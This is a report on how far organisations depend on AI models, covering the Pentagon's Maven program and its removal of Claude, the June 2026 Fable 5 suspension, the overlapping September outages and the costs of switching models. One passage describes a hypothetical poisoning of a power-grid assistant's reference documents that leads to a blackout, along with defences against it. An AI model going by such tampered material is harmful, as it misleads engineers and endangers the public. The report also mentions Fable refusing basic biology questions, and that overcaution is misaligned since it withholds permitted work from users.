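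On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved acquisition program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. Commanders can therefore plan on having it for years. The department's 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. The designation commits the military to Palantir's platform but not to any particular language model.

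Little of the larger plan has gone beyond announcement. Feinberg wants Maven to be the core of a network linking sensors and weapons across all the services and allied forces. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide that project and had not set concrete goals for measuring its progress.

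### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

Claude was the first leading AI model on the US military's classified networks. In July 2025 Anthropic won an agreement worth up to $200 million to extend AI across the Defense Department. Anthropic's terms of use barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

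The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what followed. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments that relied on it more heavily six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress had created to address sabotage by adversaries. He also barred military contractors from doing business with Anthropic. On March 5, his department's chief information officer gave its branches 180 days, until September 1, to remove the company's products.

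Two weeks before the order, one official conceded that the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government applications, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI had just agreed to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems, but sources in Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) doubted that Grok would be an equivalent replacement.

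Some users gave up Claude at once. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quote a Marine colonel who said on March 20 that the corps would not use Claude in Maven. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) shows that the department as a whole was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI in June.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic by September 10 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that its users now had ChatGPT and Grok. The last systems took longer. The Pentagon stopped using Claude about two months later than originally planned because it was built into several systems, according to a BBC report of October 5 relayed in a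 Korean article (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

So replacing the model took about seven months, even with strong political pressure and three rival suppliers eager for the work. Much of the delay seems to have come from the networks. In remarks that CSIS quotes, Michael explained that putting a model on a classified system takes far more work than running it on a public cloud, so he couldn't "just turn on a few other models". Someone has to install each model inside the closed network, and the department and its cloud providers have to test it there. They also have to repeat the testing for every new version of Claude, because each new model replaces the old one entirely.

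The same isolation protects the military from outages. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a copy of Claude once the military had installed it, and could not see what staff typed into it. A failure at Anthropic's data centres would presumably have left Maven running. In this respect the military's Claude was more like PHP, which runs on its users' own servers, than like the public chatbot. But a closed network also makes a model harder to replace.

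Officials disagree about how good the replacement is. Michael, who had helped to force the change and so had reason to defend it, said that soldiers liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Another official at the same conference told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That complaint was mostly about GenAI.mil, the department's general AI portal, which can't read the official's inbox or run agents. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the portal added two more models on August 31. More models won't fix the problem the official described, because none of them can access those tools.

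None of these accounts mentions an operation that failed because of the switch, though the military would have good reason not to publicise one. They also describe an orderly replacement, with Claude still working while engineers installed its successors. Anthropic had offered several times to help with the move. If Claude had become unavailable on the first night of the war, the military would have had no other language model ready in Maven. Michael admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". By the definition used here, Claude was close to being a hub for Maven's language features in February but no longer was by the autumn.

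Palantir's position probably got stronger. Maven's language models all connect through Palantir's platform, which the company advertises as working with any model. The Pentagon can now make model providers compete with each other, but it does so inside one contractor's software. Google was an early partner in Project Maven, the program that produced the system, and left in 2018 after its employees protested. The program was a year old at the time and continued without Google. Replacing the contractor today would mean rebuilding the connections to at least 179 data sources and retraining tens of thousands of people.

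The government also kept seeking out Anthropic while calling it a risk. Days before the designation, Hegseth had instead threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel the company to provide Claude on the department's terms. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws. The National Security Agency and NASA then began to deploy it, according to news reports. Some officials apparently thought no rival's model was good enough at finding such flaws.

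The order mostly concerned the use of Claude at run time. Government lawyers said in court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a military system, though the department could still forbid this separately, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Trade associations feared that their members would have to re-engineer products containing work done with Claude's help. That would have been a much bigger job, because many companies can't tell which of their code an AI wrote.

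### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws. On March 26, the US District Court for the Northern District of California suspended the measures while it considered the case. But it left the department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means, so the move away from Claude could continue. In its final ruling on August 27, the court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had no sound basis for the designation under the first law.

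The appeals court in Washington, D.C. considered the second law and reached the opposite result. In April, it declined to suspend the designation. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon on September 25, allowing the department to continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work. The majority accepted that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would redesign Claude to refuse certain national security work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October and that the case was still open in mid-November.

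That fear is reasonable for anyone who depends on a model, whether or not it was fairly used against Anthropic. A buyer can test a new model but can't read its weights to find out what it will refuse in untested situations. The California court noted that this is equally true of every other company's models. Switching supplier therefore doesn't remove the problem, although having several makes it less serious.

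### Civil agencies

Civil agencies stopped using Claude much faster. On the day of the president's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked access. The Treasury removed Claude within about a week. The health department told staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests it had no complete list of either. One of Anthropic's partners moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a competitor's model, apparently within a month.

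| Where Claude was in use | Time allowed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Civil agencies' staff tools | None | From hours to about a week |
| A contractor's service for the Food and Drug Administration | Not stated | Apparently a month or less |
| Maven | Six months | Under five months, if "months ago" means at least two |
| The last military systems | 180 days | About seven months |

The speed with which agencies blocked Claude, shown in the first row, suggests that they did not depend on it deeply. They could hardly have blocked it on a Friday afternoon if they had been using it to pay benefits or direct air traffic. The court's account of those weeks describes cancelled contracts and disrupted work at contractors, but no public service that stopped. The judge wasn't looking for interrupted services, so a small one could have escaped notice.

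An earlier problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention shows that a model can fail one customer while working for others. In 2025 the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A status page would not have shown these refusals as an outage. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to adapt the service to the agency's needs.

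Official inventories give a broader picture than individual stories. The US government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI outside the military, and agencies marked 227 of them, about 13%, as affecting people's rights or safety. It also records each project's stage, because a plan or a pilot can be dropped without anyone outside the agency noticing. Under rules issued in 2025, agencies label a use "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. This is a sensible test of how much authority the AI has, but an official who always follows its advice may sincerely describe it as a minor factor.

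British records from around the same time show even less live use. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically in only one or two ways, while 70% were piloting or planning it. Departments are also supposed to publish a record of each algorithm that significantly influences decisions about the public, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 in January 2025. That count is a better measure of how little departments had published than of how much AI they used. All these figures predate the current generation of agents, so they are a poor guide to present use.

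Systems listed in the same inventory can differ greatly in how serious their failures would be. ARI lists federal systems that predict flight delays, help review drug applications and analyse patterns in border crossings. If the flight-delay system fails, travellers get a worse estimate, but a flaw in the border system could for months change whom officers stop, without causing an outage.

### Hurricane forecasts

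Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center now use AI routinely. In June 2025 the center partnered with Google DeepMind, and its forecasters began consulting the company's experimental cyclone model alongside conventional ones. In DeepMind's own tests, the model's five-day forecasts of a storm's path were about as accurate as a leading European system's three-and-a-half-day forecasts. It is a specialised weather model, so a failure of ChatGPT or Claude would not affect it.

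If the center lost the model, its forecasters could still issue warnings on schedule using conventional models, which calculate the weather from the laws of physics. But people in a storm's path might get equally reliable warnings a day or so later, which could matter a great deal to a hospital that has to move its patients. The model is therefore peripheral, since the service would continue without it, but losing it could still lead to deaths.

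The authority of DeepMind's model may grow without anyone deciding to increase it. In the 2025 season, the model was among the best at predicting storms' paths. A forecaster who knows this needs a strong reason to depart from it, and over time may stop looking for reasons to do so.

The fallback also costs money to maintain, and governments might be tempted to cut spending on conventional models if AI models keep outperforming them. AI weather models generally need a description of the current atmosphere to start from, and conventional forecasting systems still produce most of these descriptions, so cutting too far could damage both kinds of forecast. For now the center has an independent method that runs every day and that its staff know how to use, which most of the organisations in this section lack.

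### Why control systems resist language models

Power stations, water works and factories run on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. In a review for Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, Thapa and colleagues explain that AI is hard to use in these systems because the equipment runs continuously, some of it is old, operators see only part of what is happening, and safety can depend on exact timing.

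Timing alone rules out many uses of large language models. When a fault hits a high-voltage line, protective equipment often has to disconnect the line within about a tenth of a second. A large language model may take longer than that to produce its first word, and the delay varies between requests. A simple relay is faster, and engineers can test exactly when it will act.

Old equipment that runs continuously is difficult to change. A controller that a water company installed 20 years ago may be unable to communicate with modern software. If the company can shut the plant for testing only once a year, and its AI provider retires each model after 18 months, the engineers might get one chance to test a model before they have to start again with the next. They will reasonably prefer a program that stays the same for decades.

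Many operators also separate their control networks from the internet to keep attackers out, so those networks can't use a model that runs in a provider's data centre. An operator could install an open-weight model inside the network, but as the Pentagon found, every model in a closed network needs its own installation and testing. Utilities have far fewer engineers to do this than the military has.

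AI is mostly used where these conditions are weaker. ARI says energy companies use it to predict which equipment needs maintenance, spot unusual events and manage demand. According to a 2024 Department of Energy report that ARI cites, researchers and companies have long used machine learning to analyse grid data. Generative AI is extending this use to planning, permits and some operational work. The department's researchers warned that general-purpose models can give different answers to the same question, which is tolerable in a first draft of a permit application but dangerous in an instruction to open a circuit breaker.

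Hospital systems divide in a similar way. A ventilator runs on fixed software, while a language model is more likely to summarise records or draft a doctor's notes. Triage falls between the two. If an AI that puts the most urgent brain scans first stops working, radiologists can still read every scan in order of arrival, but a patient with a bleed who arrived fortieth may wait for hours.

### Advice about AI in control systems

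In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies from Australia, Britain and several other countries. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI fails, use it only where the benefits justify the added risk, test and govern it, and ensure that people and automatic failsafes can override it. They say language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology. They also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run a plant by hand.

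One of their technical recommendations is to send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI a standing connection back in. A model could then use a pump's readings to predict that it will fail, but could not switch it off. The recommendation is not legally binding. It fits the sceptics' view fairly well, because an operator who followed it could lose the AI at any moment and still keep the service running.

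The electricity-grid scenario from Thapa and colleagues, outlined earlier, mainly shows that a one-way connection doesn't stop bad advice from coming back through a person. The grid company's assistant helps staff sort incidents, plan maintenance and decide what to do. It answers questions by searching engineering manuals, past incident reports, notes on the grid's layout and suppliers' notices.

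In a hypothetical example, two parallel lines each carry 60 megawatts to a town, and each can safely carry 100. An attacker edits one of the assistant's reference documents so that it gives the second line's limit as 130. During a busy night, an engineer asks the assistant whether it is safe to disconnect the first line for an urgent inspection. The assistant finds the altered document and answers that the second line can safely carry all 120 megawatts. The engineer disconnects the first line, the second overloads and its protective equipment disconnects it, and the town loses power even though the assistant had no permission to operate any equipment.

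An ordinary program that checks every switching plan against the true limits would catch this. But in the version by Thapa and colleagues, other tools and automated workflows reuse the same wrong information. If the checking program takes its limits from the altered document, it will approve the plan too. The harm may also be less visible than a blackout. The engineer might only change a protection setting or investigate the wrong fault first, which would put more strain on neighbouring systems. The grid company and its AI supplier may each assume that the other is responsible for finding the cause.

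Thapa and colleagues argue that the usual labels, such as data poisoning (planting false information for a model to use), describe parts of this event but not how it spreads. They recommend that operators verify where the assistant's documents come from, map which tools share them, set thresholds at which a question must go to a senior person, and rehearse working without the assistant.

The scenario is hypothetical, so it is evidence that the mechanism is possible, but not that it is common. A corrupted manual could also mislead an engineer who read it directly. The assistant makes this more likely because it gives one confident answer drawn from thousands of pages, so the engineer may never see the suspicious document, and because a supplier may sell the same assistant to many grid companies. The assistant is a peripheral tool by the measure of loss on removal, since the company could switch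 it off tomorrow and carry on, but it can still affect the whole grid while it is on.

### Which cases get reported

Journalists write about deployments that are new, dramatic or in dispute, and Maven is all three. Without a war and two lawsuits, outsiders would know much less about which model it used or how long it took to replace that model. A program that has forecast electricity demand for 15 years will rarely get an article, even if a utility depends on it more than soldiers depend on chatbots. Case reports therefore probably exaggerate how much authority AI has in a typical organisation, and may underestimate how much organisations depend on older, less newsworthy systems.

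The people who know most about a deployment also have reasons to report on it selectively. Palantir benefits if Maven looks indispensable, and Pentagon officials benefit if Claude looks easy to replace. Power grid operators tend to keep their failures private for security reasons. Inventories of AI uses correct some of this bias because they list routine uses as well as exciting ones, but the federal inventory leaves out classified systems like Maven.

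Cases where one model replaces another without incident may be the most underreported, and they are strong evidence against the hub view. The contractor that moved its Food and Drug Administration work to another model had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year. A 59-page court ruling mentions the switch in one sentence, and only because Anthropic had to prove that it was losing business.

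## What happened when AI services stopped

An AI outage is a natural experiment. It takes AI away from thousands of organisations at once, including many that journalists have never written about, while almost everything else stays the same. Whatever stops working probably depended on AI. Two large outages happened in 2026. A government order made Anthropic's newest models unavailable for 19 days in June, and three of the biggest AI services failed on the morning of September 3.

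What we can learn from an outage depends on how long it lasts. Suppose an insurer's AI handles 1,000 claims a day, and the insurer's staff could handle 300 by hand. A three-hour outage leaves a backlog of about 260 claims, which the AI can clear soon after it returns. This tests whether the insurer has a fallback. In a 19-day outage, the backlog grows by 700 claims a day to 13,300, and the insurer has to find another model or hire a lot of people. This tests whether it can replace the AI. Neither outage is a good guide to 2030, when the insurer may have only enough trained staff for 50 claims a day.

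A lack of reported harm is also stronger evidence that no harm occurred for some services than for others. Passengers notice when an airline stops flying, but an insurer has no reason to announce that it fell behind on its claims.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on June 9, 2026. Mythos 5, which it offered to a much smaller group, is the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

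Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, although Americans could legally have kept using them. Separating users by nationality would have been hard in one evening, especially for customers whose own programs call the model. A request from a bank's software doesn't normally include the citizenship of the employee who triggered it. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warned that such automatic requests could also fall under the rules. The firm called the restrictions the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

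*Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that Amazon researchers prompted the order by using Fable to get information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic replied that the flaws found in the demonstration it saw were minor and that other public models could find them too. The order was a single letter, and within hours every customer had lost access to Fable. Customers who had arranged to buy Fable through a second cloud provider would have lost it there too.

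Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available, so most customers could go back to the models they had used the week before. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that called the suspended models, including any that automatically used the newest version. It also told them to check contracts, data rules and validation procedures before moving the work to another model. For a regulated firm, those checks could take longer than changing the software.

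Public accounts contain plenty of advice like this but very little about what customers did. Lipczynski writes in *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk* that many organisations lost a "business-critical capability" overnight, but names none of them and works for a technology supplier. No hospital, bank or utility is known to have stopped a service because of the suspension.

This was a weak test of dependence, because customers had only had access to Fable for three days, and a careful company would still have been testing it. The most exposed customers were probably those whose software had switched to Fable automatically, and many of them could have switched back by changing a setting. Losing Opus 4.8, or every Anthropic model at once, would have been a much harder test. The removal of Claude from American military systems, which took about seven months, was closer to that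 kind of loss.

Some of the damage may also have been invisible. In April, Anthropic had first offered a preview of Mythos to companies that maintain critical infrastructure, so that they could find and fix security flaws. If a power company lost access to Mythos 5 and found a flaw on July 3 instead of June 14, its customers would have noticed nothing, but attackers would have had 19 more days to find the flaw first. On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of users. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at over 100 US companies and federal agencies. Fable came back later, even though it has more safeguards. Officials may have thought that the select group needed access most, or that its members were the easiest to trust.

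The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day with extra guardrails that sent some cybersecurity requests to the less capable Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable was refusing basic biology questions and restricting more coding tasks. A company that had tested Fable in June therefore had reason to test it again in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

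### The morning of September 3

Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok often have outages but rarely all go down at once. *Elevated errors for multiple models* (IsDown, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's status log, and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (Pulsetic, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's. *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* (CircleID) gives the start time of Grok's outage from its status log. Grok's maker, xAI, is now part of SpaceX. The times below are in UTC, seven hours ahead of California.

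| Service | Began | Ended | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 | 16:16 | An unspecified "infrastructure issue" |
| Grok | 13:30 | About 17:05 | An outage at a data centre in Memphis |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43, logged at 14:58 | 16:55 | A routing error |
| Gemini (user reports only) | About 14:45 | About 15:15 | None; Google listed no incident |

According to the status logs, the three confirmed outages overlapped for 78 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:16. Some requests still succeeded during that time. Anthropic and OpenAI reported "elevated errors", meaning that more requests than usual were failing, and OpenAI had applied a first fix by about 15:17. By 15:25, Anthropic's log listed only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as still affected, so some customers could have switched to another Claude model.

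None of the companies has confirmed a common cause. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no outages that day. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, told ITPro that it was operating normally (*Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*).

Claude and Grok could still have failed for the same reason. Their outages began seven minutes apart, and Anthropic is a customer of Grok's maker. In May, Anthropic agreed to use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee with more than 220,000 NVIDIA processors, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that Grok's maker apologised to its "compute partners" for the Memphis outage but didn't name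 them. But Anthropic also rents computers from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and it hasn't said whether its problem started in Memphis.

ChatGPT may have failed for a different reason. Some people suggested that users who had lost access to Claude and Grok overloaded it. *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* (Tauschek, 2026) describes how this can happen automatically. When one provider fails, customers' software resends its requests or sends them to another provider, which then gets far more traffic than usual. OpenAI blamed a routing error, which neither supports this theory nor rules it out. If the theory is right, customers' backup plans can spread a failure from one provider to another even when the two share no equipment.

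### How unlikely the overlap was

Suppose three services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently. The chance that all three are down at a given moment is one in a million, and a year has 31,536,000 seconds:

$$0.01^3 \times 31{,}536{,}000 \approx 32 \text{ seconds a year}$$

At that rate, it would take almost 150 years to accumulate 78 minutes. This estimate changes enormously with the assumptions, so it does not prove that the outages had a common cause.

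| Assumption | Time all three are down together |
|---|---|
| Each is down 1% of the time, independently | 32 seconds a year |
| The same, but every outage falls within the same 40 hours of the week | 9 minutes a year |
| Two of the three always fail together | 53 minutes a year |
| Each has at least a partial fault 3% of the time, within the same 40 hours | 4.2 hours a year |

Only the third row involves a shared cause. In the second row, outages cluster because people use the services most during working hours, and engineers may also change the software more then. ChatGPT's trouble on September 3 began at 7:43 a.m. in California. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) describes earlier overlapping outages at ChatGPT, Claude and the AI search service Perplexity on a Tuesday in June 2024. ChatGPT went down at 7:33 a.m. that day. Another ChatGPT outage, on July 23, 2026, began at 7:44 a.m. The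 pattern has exceptions, such as an outage two days later that began just before 2 a.m. on a Saturday.

The fourth row also counts partial faults, like those Anthropic and OpenAI reported on September 3. The 3% is illustrative, but such faults are frequent. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* counted 36 incidents in OpenAI's log for July and 19 for August. On these assumptions, a 78-minute overlap would not be unusual. People would also have remarked on an overlap between any three well-known AI services on any day of the past few years, so there were many chances for one to occur.

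One overlap isn't enough to distinguish coincidence from a shared cause. Providers sometimes publish the causes of their outages, which would be better evidence. OpenAI (2026) traced the July 23 outage to botched network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, whose automatic defences against attack then caused a second wave of failures. OpenAI (2026) attributed the Saturday outage to its own faulty configuration update, which an automated system reinstalled after engineers removed it.

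The cause matters to customers who pay for a backup, because subscribing to both Claude and Grok helps little if both depend on Memphis. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) makes a similar point about businesses that treat several providers as their fallback.

### What stopped that morning

The outages lasted about two to three and a half hours, on a Thursday during American office hours. Programmers lost their coding agents, and Cursor, which relies on other companies' models, reportedly failed along with Claude and Grok. No airline, payment network or hospital is known to have stopped. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database, mentions no physical harm and lists the affected parties as consumers, but an AI wrote the entry and it is not an official finding. *Trenutek, ko so obstali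 ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, observed that the world surprisingly did not stop and that people had to go back to writing their own code.

An analyst at the research firm Forrester told ITPro that the morning showed AI becoming "operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on". The analyst's examples, such as lost revenue and delayed decisions, were possible effects of downtime, not harms that anyone had recorded that day. The lack of visible harm is fairly strong evidence that these models weren't essential to services that would fail within three hours of losing an essential component. It's much weaker evidence about a bank's compliance department, which could lose a morning's work and catch up by Friday without telling anyone.

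Agents could make short outages more damaging. Tauschek points out that a failed request to a chatbot loses one answer, while a failed request from an agent may lose several minutes of work and leave changes half finished. Suppose the bank's payment agent from earlier sections releases $900 to the builder, then loses its connection to the model before it records the payment. When service resumes, the agent may start again and pay the builder twice, unless the payment system recognises the duplicate.

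### Ookla's count of bad days

Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) summarises an analysis by Ookla, the company behind the outage-reporting site Downdetector. Ookla examined 3.72 million reports from American users about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services, AWS and Azure, from January 1, 2025 to April 16, 2026. It counted a "high-signal disruption day" whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. The four AI services had 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of 2025, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

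Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. Without Claude, the total would have been 12, so most of the increase came from difficulties at one fast-growing company.

User growth alone can also create disruption days, because Ookla used one median for the whole period. A service might get 20 reports a day for the first 243 days, then 220 a day for the other 228 because its user base has grown elevenfold. The median would still be 20, so every day after the growth would exceed the threshold of 200, even though the service was no less reliable for each user. Claude's case is less extreme, because its reports rose from almost nothing to a steady level in mid-July 2025, before the midpoint of the period. But if its user base kept growing after that, the same effect would have inflated its count of disruption days for early 2026.

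Anthropic's own figures still suggest that the trouble was real. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports that Claude's API was available about 99.05% of the time in the 90 days to late April, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. Notebookcheck found that availability had improved to 99.5% by early September, with about 11 hours of disruption. OpenAI's API did far better, with 99.94% availability and a little over an hour of disruption.

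Reports from users are also a poor measure of an outage's severity. On September 3, ChatGPT's reports peaked at more than 35,000 in the United States, compared with roughly 1,400 for Claude and 1,200 for Grok, although both of those had problems for longer. The numbers mostly reflect how many people use each chatbot. If an API failure stopped a hospital's records software, the staff would probably complain to the software company rather than on Downdetector. Downdetector can also fail along with the services it tracks. Pingoru's *Ookla Outage History* lists a 22-hour disruption to the site that began during the Cloudflare failure of November 2025.

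Claude's API was down for about 20 hours in early 2026. An essential service that relied on it without a fallback would probably have failed publicly, but none did. The Uptime Institute suggests that poor reliability may slow the adoption of AI in critical systems, which would help explain why there were no such failures. If so, more reliable AI could lead to deeper dependence, because companies are more likely to drop a fallback they use for one hour a year than one they use every week.

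### Italy's ban and the early ChatGPT outages

Economists have measured what people produced when ChatGPT was unavailable, but mostly in its first years. In late March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy for about four weeks.

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the daily output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, in Italy and other European countries, before and after the ban. This method is called difference-in-differences. If output falls by four units a day in Italy and by one elsewhere because of a holiday, the estimated effect of the ban is a drop of three. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two working days and then recovered.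 They also found increased use of tools to get around the block.

In the later version, which covered more than 36,000 users, the drop of one half did not hold as a general result. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The quick recovery in the first version could mean that programmers easily returned to their old methods or that they easily evaded the ban. These explanations have opposite implications for how much they depended on ChatGPT.

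Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, shares in Italian companies with more exposure to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. That difference reflects what investors expected the companies to lose, which may be much more than they actually lost in four weeks. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies that had just released news. The stock exchanges stayed open, but some investors were apparently using ChatGPT to interpret the news and traded less without it.

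The causal analysis in these studies is careful, but it covers people typing questions into a chatbot in 2023 and soon after. Few organisations then had agents, or live services that called a model thousands of times an hour. A similar study of programmers on September 3, 2026 would be far more useful.

### When established hubs failed

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and Delta alone cancelled about 7,000 over five days. Hospitals postponed non-urgent operations, and many doctors' surgeries in England could not open patients' records. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but crashed computers couldn't download the correction, so staff had to repair many of them by hand.

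The AWS failure of October 20, 2025 began with a defect in the automated system that manages internet addresses for one of its databases. According to Tauschek, the fault spread to other AWS services and took more than 14 hours to resolve. The disrupted services included Snapchat, Slack, ChatGPT, the American payment app Venmo and online banking at Lloyds in Britain. On November 18, Cloudflare's network failed after a file that helps it detect bots doubled in size and crashed the software that handles traffic. The main disruption lasted just over three hours and made ChatGPT and the social network X unreachable for many users.

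| Failure | Length | Flights | Payments | Hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Days, for many customers | Thousands cancelled | Some banks disrupted | Non-urgent operations postponed |
| AWS, October 2025 | More than 14 hours | No mass cancellations | Some payment and banking apps failed | No widespread closures |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | About 3 hours, almost 6 to full recovery | No mass cancellations | Some websites unreachable | No widespread closures |
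| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | 19 days | None known | None known | None known |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | About 2 to 3.5 hours each | None known | None known | None known |

No AI outage is known to have caused disruption on the scale of CrowdStrike's update, or even to have interrupted payments as the AWS failure did. Duration can't explain the difference, because the September outages lasted about as long as the Cloudflare failure, and the Fable suspension lasted weeks.

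How much a failure disrupts depends partly on how the component is installed. CrowdStrike's software runs deep inside the operating system, with permission to block almost anything, so its failure stopped entire computers, including airline check-in machines whose owners had never considered it part of the check-in process. When a model fails, the program that called it usually gets an error message and can carry on with something else. A model could cause similar disruption if, for example, an airline's check-in desks needed an AI's approval to issue each boarding pass.

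There is clearer evidence of AI services failing because of other companies' outages than of other companies failing because of AI outages. ChatGPT went down during outages at AWS and Cloudflare, and again in July 2026 when its infrastructure provider did. Tauschek describes how a Google Cloud failure in June 2025 cut off storage that some Cloudflare services relied on, so customers who had bought from both companies lost parts of both. A bank that adds an AI model to its payment system therefore also becomes exposed to failures at the model provider's suppliers.

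The owners of established hubs have learned from these failures. Cloudflare now introduces configuration changes gradually and monitors their effects, instead of sending them to its whole network at once. OpenAI made similar plans after its Saturday outage in July. Customers can also protect themselves. When an AWS storage service failed for more than four hours in 2017, Netflix stayed online because its engineers had designed it to keep working when parts of it failed.

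That failure came 11 years after AWS began selling storage. By then, many companies had built their whole business on it. ChatGPT has been public for only four years, and most of the agents that might make an outage serious are much newer.

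## Whether one AI model can stand in for another

A backup model protects a bank only if the bank can move its work there in time and the backup doesn't fail in the same way. If both conditions held everywhere, customers could replace any model that failed, and no single model would be a hub. Researchers have partly measured these conditions, mostly with benchmarks and rarely in live services.

### What has to change

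Suppose the bank from earlier sections wants to move its payment agent to another provider's model. Its staff have to do at least five things:

1. Rewrite the prompts, the standing instructions that tell the model how to handle payments. Engineers usually tune these to one model by trial and error.
2. Reconnect the tools, such as the sanctions database. With a shared standard like MCP, this may only mean changing some settings.
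3. Repeat the tests, because the new model may skip a check that the old one always ran.
4. Get security approval, which means finding out where the new provider processes payment data and who can see it.
5. Agree data terms, such as how long the provider keeps customers' details and whether it may train on them.

The bank can get security approval and sign a contract years before it needs them. Testing is harder in advance, because the bank's service and the provider's models keep changing.

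Some companies do switch models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) lists integrations, prompt libraries and in-house test suites among the costs of switching, but cites a report that the start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek. A start-up trying to cut its bills can accept more risk than a bank handling its customers' money.

### What a switch costs

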